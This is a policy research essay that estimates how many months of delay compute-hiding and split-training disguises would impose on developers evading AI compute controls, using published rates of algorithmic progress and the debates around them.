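Scher's figures are higher partly because his lines pass only through the models that set records for efficiency. If the database understates a model's compute, that model is likely to look like a record and steepen the line. An early version of his analysis gave about 200× because the database had wrong entries for a few outliers. The first model on a line can also distort it. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score level as Grok 3 about a week later with much less compute, but algorithms did not improve that much in a week.

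Studies based on benchmarks also count improvements that the 2024 paper excludes. Davidson and colleagues found that individual improvements made after pretraining were usually equivalent to a 5× to 30× increase in compute, and Ho estimates a gain of about 10× from early reasoning models. Spread over two years, a single 10× gain would multiply the yearly rate by about 3.2, raising a pretraining rate of 3× a year to between 9× and 10×, close to Ho's best guess. The rate would return to 3× once all developers had adopted the improvement, unless they found another of similar size.

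Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, lowers the measured compute further because estimates usually count only the smaller model's own training run. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took only 3% of its training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main analysis, and including them changed the result only from 6× to 5×. But developers often don't say whether they distilled a model, so the comparison may not have separated the two groups well. Scher keeps distilled models because later developers will normally have access to earlier models.

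All the estimates rely on few observations. The weighted mean of 57× depends heavily on one score level, where six models over less than seven months produced a slope of 30,000× a year. Leaving out that level reduces the weighted mean to about 25× and leaves the median at about 16×. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models directly in a similar way and found rates from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. The medians are more informative than the means because one extreme slope has little effect on them.

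### What the headline figures count

Steven Byrnes (2026) made the most detailed criticism of the lower estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience of training language models, argues that the familiar figures of 3× to 4× a year do not describe a steady flow of better learning algorithms. He estimates that such algorithms have added less than 10× in total, or about 30% a year, since developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer around 2018. The largest gain in his estimate, 2× to 3×, comes from mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token.

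Byrnes attributes the rest of the progress to other causes. Some techniques let models handle much longer inputs. Engineers also tune software to particular chips, but those gains are limited because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. Better data, including distilled data, has helped a great deal. He thinks reinforcement learning and similar changes aren't easy to express as efficiency gains.

Byrnes objects that the 2024 paper's method can count gains from scale as algorithmic progress. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at 2025's compute than at 2018's. If developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their runs, the method would still show 10× progress by 2025, or about 40% a year, although no algorithm had improved. A commenter replied that the paper's data include many models of different sizes and dates, so it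 should in principle be possible to separate the effects of scale and time. Byrnes answered that he meant only that the result is easy to misread, not that the paper made a mistake.

Ho largely accepted the point about scale. He wrote that almost all existing estimates were misleading because much of the measured gain came from better data and from scaling up a few innovations. He also noted that the experiments behind this argument stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, with the results extrapolated to 10²³. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and calls the usual model, in which algorithms help equally at every scale, misspecified.

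Byrnes also doubts the figure of about 4× a year that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave in 2025, which would mean a 16,000-fold gain over seven years. One commenter pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the rate over the whole period. Byrnes suspects that the figure includes some double counting. Suppose a company adds chips, the share of their peak speed that it can use falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers restore it to 60%. If the growth in compute already includes the new chips at full value, treating the recovery as 1.5× algorithmic progress would count it twice. The same mistake is possible with hidden runs, because their throughput penalty already measures how well the chips are used, so g should exclude such gains.

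As a check, Byrnes considered nanochat, a small open project that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. He guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for 6× of this, better learning algorithms for 5×, engineering for 2.5× and better data for 8×. Excluding hardware leaves a 100-fold fall, or about 1.9× a year. This catch-up progress is far slower than Scher's, which covers a much shorter period.

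Several replies argued that Byrnes counted too little algorithmic progress. One commenter listed innovations in recent Chinese models that Gundlach's experiments had not tested, and credited one of them, the Muon optimizer, with a gain of about 2× on its own. One of Gundlach's co-authors responded that their paper covered only 2012 to mid-2023. Another commenter wanted to include reinforcement learning, because a small model trained with it can match a larger one trained without it.

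A commenter also argued that distillation should bring only one large improvement, since small and large models would improve together afterwards. Byrnes replied that a stronger teacher produces a better student of the same size, so each time the teacher improves, developers can reach the same capability with a smaller student. If he is right, distillation can keep lowering the cost of catching up for as long as someone else keeps training better models.

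Byrnes accepts that newer models are much better than older ones trained with the same compute, and his argument is about why. The causes matter to an evader because anyone can use a published algorithm, but distillation requires access to a stronger model. The dependence on scale also makes it unclear how much a developer with little compute would benefit.

### The rate that suits an evader

An evader trying to reach a capability that others already have benefits from catch-up progress. The most useful central figure for this is about 10× a year, a halving time of 3.6 months. It is both Ho's best guess and the median of the direct comparisons by Ho, Denain and colleagues, and it is slightly below Shah's forecast of 13× and Scher's median of 16×. These figures draw on overlapping data about the same models, so they are not independent, and any bias towards benchmarks would affect them all.

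A rate of 3× a year is a reasonable slow case. It suits an evader who can't distil a stronger model or make much use of new methods after pretraining, and it most closely matches the penalties measured at equal loss. Longer comparisons also support a rate below 10×. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on a test of general knowledge, an improvement Ho converts to 2× to 5× a year. He also calculates that 10× a year over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency, which he finds hard to believe because the two designs are so similar. The 10× rate is therefore a better estimate for the next year or two than for a decade.

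For a fast case, 20× is easier to defend than 60× because it is Scher's own judgement, while 60× depends on the one extreme score level. Papers from the second half of 2026 have not settled on one rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* takes its baseline from estimates near 3×, while *The Closing Window* cites the whole range from 3× to 60×. *The Closing Window* also warns that if such progress continued, governing compute would probably become infeasible at some point, for example if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

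## Turning lost compute into months of delay

Disguising a training run increases the compute needed to train a model. The delay equivalent is the time algorithmic progress takes to offset that increase.

Take an evader with a hidden facility of fixed size. Without a disguise, the facility could train a certain model in three months, using compute C. With a disguise whose multiplier is m, the same model needs m × C, which the facility can't deliver in three months. So the evader waits. After t years of progress at rate g, the disguised run needs only m × C / g^t, and it fits into three months again once

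m × C / g^t = C

C cancels, leaving g^t = m. Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides gives t = ln m / ln g in years, or

delay equivalent in months = 12 × ln m / ln g

Of the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp timed, the one that slowed training the most reduced throughput by 69.3%, so a disguised run needs 3.26 times as much compute. If algorithms improve 3× a year, the disguised run will need 1.09 times as much compute after one year as an undisguised run needs today, and the same amount after 12.9 months. This delay doesn't depend on the size of the facility or the choice of model.

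The delay also equals the number of doublings in the multiplier times the time algorithmic progress takes to halve the compute needed for training. A multiplier of 3.26× is 1.7 doublings. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by 3× a year, each doubling takes 7.6 months to cancel, so the delay is about 13 months.

Because delay grows with the logarithm of the compute penalty, penalties that multiply in compute add up in months. If algorithmic progress is 3× a year, a 5% hidden share (a 20× penalty) delays a run by 32.7 months and a 1.9× disguise penalty delays it by 7.0, for a total of 39.7 months. Rahman and MIRI estimate that the memory rule for small clusters adds a penalty of 1.5× to 2×, which is 4.4 to 7.6 more months at the same rate, whatever other controls are in force. Tightening a control also has diminishing returns. Cutting the hidden share from 5% to 2.5% adds the same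 7.6 months as cutting it from 50% to 25%, and is probably much harder.

### Four premises

The formula assumes that the multiplier is constant, meaning that hiding a run wastes the same proportion of compute whether the evader trains now or after the delay. This assumption is doubtful for split training, where the multiplier depends on the size of the run.

The conversion also assumes that the evader's algorithms improve at rate g. The published rates describe developers who work in the open, exchange staff and read each other's papers. A secret project's algorithms may improve faster or slower.

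The conversion to months must also hold the evader's hardware fixed, including the number of chips, their type and the length of the run. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between a leading country and a rival six months behind. A rival that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capability. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months, and more compute speeds up research. A rival that broke the agreement at month 24 would need only 5.74 months. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan took several of them from an AI Futures Project scenario, but growth in the chip stock also makes a fixed hidden share more useful. At that growth rate the stock is 16 times larger after 24 months, so 5% of it equals 80% of the original stock.

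Finally, effective compute has to determine capability, so that tripling the quality of the algorithms helps as much as tripling the training compute. Whitfill and colleagues write this as Y = F(A × C), where Y is the time horizon, A the quality of the algorithms and C the training compute. They tested whether compute lengthens the time horizon at the same rate in model families with different algorithms, as the equation implies. One common slope explained about 91% of the variation within two families, and 95% after they corrected for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. They don't consider this decisive, because they tested only two families and the gains from compute seemed to level off for the largest models.

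A related assumption is that algorithms improve equally fast for small and large training runs. Ho, Denain and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. They say the compute needed might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they had too little data to check. DeepSeek-V3 is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Its developer offset a shortage of advanced chips with better algorithms, and according to Epoch AI, the most valuable of those algorithms work best at large scale.

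### The designs in months

The table applies the formula to six multipliers from research on disguised and split training. The researchers who measured or modelled these costs did not convert them into months. The annual rates of algorithmic progress are the historical estimate for pretraining (3×), the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (6×), the best guess for a developer catching up with others (10×) and the highest estimate, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

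| Obstacle for the evader | Multiplier | Months at 3× a year | At 6× | At 10× | At 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% of throughput lost | 1.39× | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 93% more compute | 1.93× | 7.2 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 69% of throughput lost | 3.26× | 12.9 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| 267% more compute | 3.67× | 14.2 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Splitting a 10²⁵ FLOP run across small sites | 4.33× | 16.0 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 4.3 |
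| 5% hidden share | 20× | 32.7 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 8.8 |

The six rows rank the same in every column. Within a column, every delay is divided by the same ln g, so a 5% hidden share always causes 2.5 times as much delay as a 69% loss of throughput. A government could therefore rank designs without knowing how fast algorithms improve, as long as the same rate applies to all of them, but it could not say how many months of delay each one would cause.

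The middle three of the six multipliers are too close to rank reliably. Without the penalty for overtraining a small model, the multiplier for splitting falls to 2.7×, or 10.9 months at 3× a year, which puts it below the other two. Kimpson and colleagues give their 267% figure a 33-point margin, which corresponds to delays of 13.2 to 15.1 months, and the 69% figure leaves out any learning penalty. The 5% hidden share is clearly the largest obstacle, and the 93% penalty is clearly smaller than the middle three. The 28% row is calculated from the low end of a measured range, but the detector caught that disguise every time.

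The table's splitting row probably understates the delay at the faster rates of algorithmic progress. Rahman lets the simulated run last up to two years, a limit that depends on an agreement slowing progress to 1.5× a year. At that rate, a 4.33× loss of compute equals 43 months of delay. At faster rates, an evader would want a shorter run, which needs more sites and loses more compute.

The 5% row also assumes that a verifier can account for the other 95% of capacity. Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone aren't enough to do this.

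### How wide the range becomes

Ho, Denain and colleagues' 95% intervals for algorithmic progress run from 1× to 50× a year across the three model families they used. At 50×, a 3.26× multiplier equals 3.6 months of delay. At 1×, algorithms don't improve, so the evader never makes up for the lost compute.

The lowest estimate, 1× a year, is rounded. It comes from Llama 2, whose published slopes give about 1.3× a year before rounding. At that rate, a 3.26× multiplier would correspond to about four and a half years of progress, and a 5% hidden share to more than eleven. The central estimates for the three families also differ.

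| Family used to estimate the rate | Rate per year (95% interval) | Delay for 3.26×, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5× (2× to 10×) | 8.8 (6.2 to 20.4) |
| Llama 2 | 4× (1× to 10×) | 10.2 (6.2 to no limit) |
| Llama 3.1 | 20× (7× to 50×) | 4.7 (3.6 to 7.3) |

Errors in g matter most when g is low. Lowering g from 3× to 2× adds 7.5 months to the delay for a 3.26× compute loss, while lowering it from 60× to 50× adds less than a week. For the same reason, the delay at a central value of g is shorter than the average delay over the plausible range. If g were equally likely to be 2× or 50×, the average delay would be 12.0 months, but the formula gives only 6.2 months at 10×, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. A government that wants to be safe should not plan on either figure, because the delay would be only 3.6 months if g turned out to be 50×.

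Uncertainty in the multipliers affects the delay much less than uncertainty in g does. Kimpson and colleagues' margin of 33 points changes the delay for the 267% disguise by about two months when g is 3× a year. Raising g from 2× to 50×, the 80% interval in Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, shortens it from 22.5 months to 4.0. Better experiments on disguises would help rank the designs but would hardly narrow the range of estimated delays.

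### Two clocks

The calculation so far counts only algorithmic progress, but leading developers also use more chips every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in training compute for frontier language models (the largest of their time) at 5× a year since 2020. With algorithms improving 3× a year, the effective compute of the leading runs grows 15× a year. Dividing by ln 15 instead of ln 3 cuts the delay for a 3.26× multiplier from 12.9 months to 5.2.

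Both figures are correct, but they measure different delays. The algorithm clock, which gives 12.9 months, measures how long a hidden facility of fixed size must wait before it can train a model of a given capability. This matters to a government that has banned a kind of model and wants to know how long the ban will hold against chips it failed to find. The frontier clock, which gives 5.2 months, measures how far a disguise puts an evader behind the leading developers if the evader adds chips as fast as they do. If an evader always has as many chips as the leader but loses a factor of 3.26 to the disguise, its effective compute today equals the leader's 5.2 months ago. The gap will still be 5.2 months next year because both are growing at the same rate.

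Gan also distinguishes lag from catch-up time. The rival has the capability the leader had six months earlier, but it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. In Gan's model, catching up takes longer than the lag because the rival initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, and that help fades as the gap closes. On the algorithm clock, it takes longer because the evader adds no chips. In either case, a government that mistakes the lag for the catch-up time will misjudge how long it has to respond.

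The frontier clock is less sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Delay for 3.26×, algorithm clock | Delay for 3.26×, frontier clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (none) | No limit | 8.8 months |
| 2× | 20.4 months | 6.2 months |
| 3× | 12.9 months | 5.2 months |
| 6× | 7.9 months | 4.2 months |
| 10× | 6.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 60× | 3.5 months | 2.5 months |

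Compute growth accounts for much of the frontier clock, and researchers know its rate fairly well. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year, and across that range the 5.2-month delay varies only from 4.9 to 5.7 months.

Capability scores provide a check on the frontier clock without splitting progress between chips and algorithms. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built from benchmarks, the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They calculate that about 0.3 of those units would have come from better algorithms even if compute had stayed fixed. At their average slope of 0.168 units per unit of ln(FLOP), a 3.26× loss of compute lowers the score by 0.168 × ln 3.26, or 0.2 units, about the spread among the ten best models of the time. The frontier gains 0.2 units in 4.3 months, and better algorithms alone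 would take 8 months. Both figures closely match the 6× row of the table, as expected, because the 6× comes from the same data. The slope is the weak point, and using the lowest and highest slopes among the three families changes the 4.3 months to between 3.1 and 5.2.

Whitfill and colleagues have published a similar conversion, from slower growth in compute to years of delay. They used OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, to estimate when models would complete tasks that take a person a month. At 50% reliability, the date moved from 2029 to 2033. In their model, algorithmic progress also depends on compute because researchers need chips for experiments, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If that is right, every delay on both clocks would double. For a 3.26× multiplier, the delay would be 25.8 months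 on the algorithm clock and 10.5 months on the frontier clock. The model assumes that AI systems cannot speed up their own improvement without more chips. If they can, both delays would be shorter.

The algorithm clock is the relevant one for a government enforcing a compute threshold. If algorithms improve 3× a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 3.3 × 10²⁴ after a year to keep out the same models. At 60× a year, it would have to fall to 1.7 × 10²³. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some AI research as well. The formula supports this, since slowing algorithmic progress from 3× to 1.5× a year, the rate Rahman assumes under an agreement, makes every delay 2.7 times as long. For a disguise with a 3.26× multiplier, that has the same effect as raising the multiplier to about 25×, which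 is higher than the multiplier in any single row of the comparison table.

### Running for longer

Instead of waiting for algorithmic progress, the evader can train the model on the same chips for longer. With a multiplier of 3.26×, a three-month run would take 9.8 months and finish 6.8 months later than the open run, compared with 12.9 months later if the evader waited.

An evader can't stretch a run indefinitely, because it normally has to choose its algorithms at the start and misses later improvements. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) derives the limit for a developer who wants the most compute by a fixed deadline. Starting later gives the developer better tools but less time to use them. If the tools improve at a continuous rate of r per month, postponing the start by a month improves the whole run by a fraction of about r, but shortens a run of L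 months by a fraction 1/L. The gain equals the loss when L = 1/r, so that is the limit. When several things improve at once, their rates add, which gives the limit that Rahman uses, 1 divided by the sum of the growth rates.

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so growth of 3× a year is a rate of 1.10. With the 2022 figures that Sevilla and colleagues used, hardware improvement alone gave a limit of 3.6 years. Adding better algorithms cut it to 1.2 years, and adding growing budgets as well cut it to 6.5 months.

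Budgets matter less if a developer can add new chips partway through a run, because it no longer has to wait for the money before starting. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026, with the algorithms still fixed at the start, and got a limit of 10.2 months. They think all their limits are probably too long, since developers who are unsure about future progress have a reason to avoid long commitments. Epoch AI has since updated the calculation, leaving out budgets and assuming that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.35×. This gives a limit of 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2.

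An evader with fixed chips and a fixed budget gains only from algorithms, so its limit on run length is 12 / ln g months. That is 10.9 months if algorithms improve 3× a year, 6.7 at 6× and 2.9 at 60×. The delay formula is this limit multiplied by ln m. The evader's best plan is to start at once if the stretched run fits within the limit, and otherwise to wait until better algorithms have shortened the run to the limit. The table compares the two calculations for a run that would take three months in the open, with algorithms improving 3× a year.

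| Obstacle | Length of the stretched run | Best plan | Finishes later than the open run by | Delay formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% more compute | 5.8 months | Start now | 2.8 months | 7.2 months |
| 69% of throughput lost | 9.8 months | Start now | 6.8 months | 12.9 months |
| 267% more compute | 11.0 months | Start almost at once | 8.0 months | 14.2 months |
| 5% hidden share | 60 months | Wait 18.6 months, then run for 10.9 | 26.5 months | 32.7 months |

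The delay formula gives an upper bound on the time that an evader with a fixed facility must lose. An evader who picks the start date well loses less, unless the open run was already as long as is sensible. The difference is largest for modest penalties and slow progress, where the 7.2-month delay from the 93% penalty falls to 2.8 months. It almost disappears when progress is 60× a year, because three months is already about the longest sensible run.

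This table leaves out splitting because Rahman's run is already stretched to two years. For evaders inside a monitored building, a longer run also gives an inspector or informer more months to find it, a risk the formula doesn't include.

The limit on training time could also slow the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, and expects it to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×, and a 3.26× multiplier would put an evader 6.0 months behind the frontier instead of 5.2. Epoch AI notes that developers could make up the difference by training on more chips.

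## Whether a hidden developer benefits from algorithmic progress at the measured rate

The published values of g come from developers whose compute grew every year and who could run large experiments. A hidden project may lack both, along with access to other people's research, and would then wait longer than the delay formula predicts. AI systems that do research could shorten the wait.

### Gains that grow with compute

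Most estimates of g assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped its components for alternatives one at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most components improved efficiency by less than 2×. The modern transformer as a whole was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. For improvements they could not test, they used published estimates of about 2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better tokenizers. These gains multiply to about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

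To look for the rest, they trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9× at an easy loss target to 29× at a harder one. When they extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of 2023, a transformer sized by the rules of 2020 was 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. Switching to the Chinchilla rule multiplied efficiency by a further 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360×. The transformer and Chinchilla gains, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of that total in logarithmic terms.

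The extrapolation covers about six orders of magnitude, so small errors in the scaling exponents become large errors in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM's and transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. They also acknowledge that more thorough tuning might improve how LSTMs scale, which would make the transformer's gain depend less on compute.

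Sanderson and colleagues drew a similar distinction earlier in 2025. They call an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only in large runs. In tests on small copies of GPT-2, three compute-independent improvements gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×. That figure may be slightly too high, because one of the three, FlashAttention, saves time without reducing the number of operations. The compute-dependent improvements made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. Sanderson and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at 20× to 50×, based on the translation results in the original transformer paper. Henry Josephson, one of the co-authors, wrote for Epoch AI that compute-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain.

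An evader planning a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would get the full benefit of the transformer and of Chinchilla's rule, because its run would be nearly 80 times the size at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated their 3,360× figure. The objection concerns future progress. If much of the measured g came from running the same algorithms with ever more compute, a hidden facility of fixed size will not get that part of it.

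Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates how much slower algorithmic progress is when training compute doesn't grow, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold as compute grew along its actual path, doubling about every 7 months, but only 155-fold for runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, doubling about every 13 months. For a 3.26× multiplier, the largest slowdown that Gargiulo and Kulp measured, the longer doubling time increases the delay from about 12 months to 22.

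The 13-month figure is uncertain in both directions. It applies to runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a different fixed amount of compute would give a different figure. It also comes almost entirely from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, so without another change that large, progress at fixed compute would be much slower. Forethought, a research organisation, says the gain from mixture-of-experts probably depends on scale too. It cites two studies that put this gain at 7× and 20×, well above the constant 2× that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

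### An evader held to a tenth of the compute

Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents that can be used to estimate how much less a smaller developer gains from a scale-dependent algorithm. Reducible loss scales as compute to the power −0.093 for a modern transformer and −0.067 for an LSTM. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with compute C. The transformer's gain, measured as the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute, grows as C^0.39, so a developer with a tenth of the compute gets 10^−0.39, or 41%, of the gain.

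Suppose a new algorithm improves on the transformer in the same way. If it multiplies an open developer's effective compute by 10, it multiplies the effective compute of an evader with a tenth of the chips by only 4.1. An improvement that worked equally well at every scale would let the evader match the open developer's previous model, but this one leaves the evader's effective compute short by a factor of 2.4.

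If algorithmic progress is 3× a year, a tenfold shortage of compute is worth 25 months, and the extra factor of 2.4 adds about 10. If the difference between the exponents is a quarter smaller or larger, the factor adds 7 to 12 months. For a disguise with a multiplier of 3.26×, the multiplier becomes 3.26^1.39, or 5.2×, and the delay rises from 12.9 months to 17.9.

This estimate assumes that one such invention arrives during the wait, which might not happen. Current developers and evaders both already use transformers, so the switch from LSTMs gives neither an advantage over the other. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the same series of growing mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs and not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. A high past rate measured against an old design is therefore weak evidence that an evader who starts with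 today's algorithms will soon have much better ones.

Better data may explain much of past algorithmic progress and may help small runs as much as large ones, which would favour the evader. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author compared changes in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with changes in public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Data mattered more in their tests, although they consider it naive to conclude that the work on models was unimportant. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering data helps small runs and can harm large ones, which would favour the developer with less compute.

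The other reply is that estimates of catch-up progress already include any disadvantage of small scale, because they come from smaller runs that matched larger ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, made up for a tenfold shortage of compute in about 7.5 months, much less than the 25 to 35 months calculated above. The scale objection is therefore a good reason to lower the 3× rate but a weaker reason to lower the 10× catch-up rate. However, part of the catch-up rate comes from distillation, which an evader may not be able to use, and part comes from reinforcement learning. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning depends on scale, because a small model may succeed too rarely for training to reinforce anything, but it finds no conclusive evidence.

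### The compute needed to find improvements

Researchers have to test new algorithms, and the tests run on the same kind of chips that a verifier monitors. If hiding an experiment wastes as much compute as hiding a training run, the evader's research slows down. This would lengthen the delay by an amount that depends on how large the experiments are.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the original paper gave enough detail, it estimates the total FLOP of the experiments behind each innovation and the speed of the hardware. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at the speed of eight H100s, would have allowed about half of the innovations. The transformer took only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop, on eight older chips that were together slower than one H100. A quarter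 of the innovations took almost no operations to develop because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, though some of those needed many chips to test.

A verifier would struggle to find experiments this small. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), half of the innovations took less than about 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s at 40% of peak speed could do that much computation in under four days, and MIRI's proposed agreement would not require anyone to register a cluster of that size. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

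If every innovation contributed equally, losing half of them would halve the rate of progress on a log scale. Progress would slow from 3× to 1.7× a year, and the delay for a 3.26× multiplier would double to 25.8 months. Barnett thinks his count overstates the effect of a cap, since researchers could use their compute more carefully or run their chips for longer. The innovations also differ greatly in value, and the most valuable one would have been well within the limits.

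His estimates are also too low because they cover only the experiments that researchers published, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. Scher cites engineers who report that many ideas succeed in small experiments and then fail in larger ones. An evader that adopts someone else's tested idea avoids most of this extra work, but one that relies on its own research has to do it.

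The compute used to develop algorithmic innovations is also rising. Barnett found that it grew 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.4×) among innovations that needed a significant amount. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware used will be as fast as about 1,000 H100s, more than 60 times the size of an unregistered cluster. Controls that would have had little effect on past research could then considerably slow a hidden developer working independently.

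Josephson and Tom Davidson, lead author of the 2023 paper that defined compute-equivalent gain, disagree about whether researchers need such large experiments. Davidson argues that they can extrapolate from smaller ones, and notes that algorithms have kept improving even though few groups can afford a full-scale run. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. This is enough to show which ideas work at scale, but more than most outsiders have. His reply is persuasive for leading companies. The transformer is an exception, since its advantage in translation was already at least 20× in a run of only 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

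The model from Whitfill and colleagues ties algorithmic progress to experimental compute. A variant in their appendix also includes researchers:

growth of algorithms = 0.95 × (0.33 × growth of experimental compute + 0.67 × growth of research staff)

The growth rates are again logarithms of yearly factors, and the coefficients are estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown 1.6× a year. If experimental compute grows 4× a year, the formula gives algorithmic progress of 2.1× a year. If experimental compute is frozen while staff keeps growing, it gives 1.35× a year, and the delay for a 3.26× multiplier rises from 19 months to 47. These are long-run rates, so an evader whose compute has just stopped growing would slow down only gradually.

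However, the formula describes a developer that discovers everything itself. An evader that can read other people's research also benefits from the experiments they run on their own chips. Export controls on one country don't affect research elsewhere, so if a rival there can copy that research, its g should stay close to the measured rate. A limit on everyone's chips would slow algorithmic progress for all developers, including the evader.

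### Progress under an agreement

An international agreement could restrict research as well as chips. MIRI's draft agreement restricts both and is meant to stop algorithmic progress completely. After corresponding with the people who drafted it, Rahman instead assumed progress of 1.5× a year, because a partial slowdown seemed more realistic. At that rate, a 3.26× multiplier delays an evader by 35 months instead of 12.9.

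Rahman describes this as a reduction of over 75% in the rate of progress, comparing growth of 200% a year with growth of 50%. The delay depends on the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, and that logarithm falls by only 63%.

The 1.5× rate is an assumption, and Scher's informal estimate suggests that progress could be slower still. He expects legal penalties, stigma and lost investment to cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. He does not convert it into a rate of progress, which would depend on how strongly progress responds to effort. Nobody knows that for a cut this large. The table starts from progress of 3× a year and shows two possibilities, with the resulting delay for a 3.26× multiplier.

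| Research effort that remains | If progress is proportional to effort | If progress is proportional to the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.12× a year, 11 years | 1.4× a year, 3.4 years |
| 1% | 1.01× a year, over 100 years | 1.12× a year, 11 years |

Rahman's 1.5× is close to the most optimistic case for the evader, in which a tenth of the effort remains and progress scales with the square root of effort.

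A worldwide average may not describe the evader, though. Scher's list of likely violators begins with secret state projects. A government that breaks the agreement has no reason to cut its own research by 90%, so the agreement would mainly reduce what the project could learn from others. The project would also have to recruit from a small population of researchers, which Scher puts at thousands to tens of thousands worldwide. *The Closing Window* suggests that other governments might notice if leading researchers disappeared into a secret programme.

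Forethought argues that if most gains depend on scale, a hard cap on the size of training runs would remain effective for longer than the 3× rate implies, and governments would have less need to restrict research. This correction is fair but modest over several years, because even with a 13-month halving time, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall almost sevenfold in three years.

An agreement that lets compute keep growing would be less effective at slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought's example is AI 2040, a proposal under which the largest training runs would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while governments slow algorithmic research. Larger runs make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice, because even a poor implementation of a much better algorithm beats a carefully tuned old one. If licensed developers publish these improvements or fail to protect them,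 a hidden developer gets them without running the experiments.

### Secrecy and lost experience

Barnett's catalogue also shows how much a developer can depend on other people's work. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3, and even five may overstate its share, because he expects companies to cite their own work more readily than others'. If the other twelve had been secret and all 17 were equally valuable, progress of 3× a year would have fallen to 1.4×, and the delay for a 3.26× multiplier would be 44 months.

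Secrecy could therefore lengthen the delay by as much as an agreement to slow research. Scher's proposed measures include reviewing sensitive research before publication and preventing algorithms and data from spreading. But methods that developers have already published would remain available. Companies also kept many of their methods private during the period the catch-up estimates cover, so those estimates already reflect the effect of some secrecy. Only additional secrecy would lower g, and theft or departing employees could undo it.

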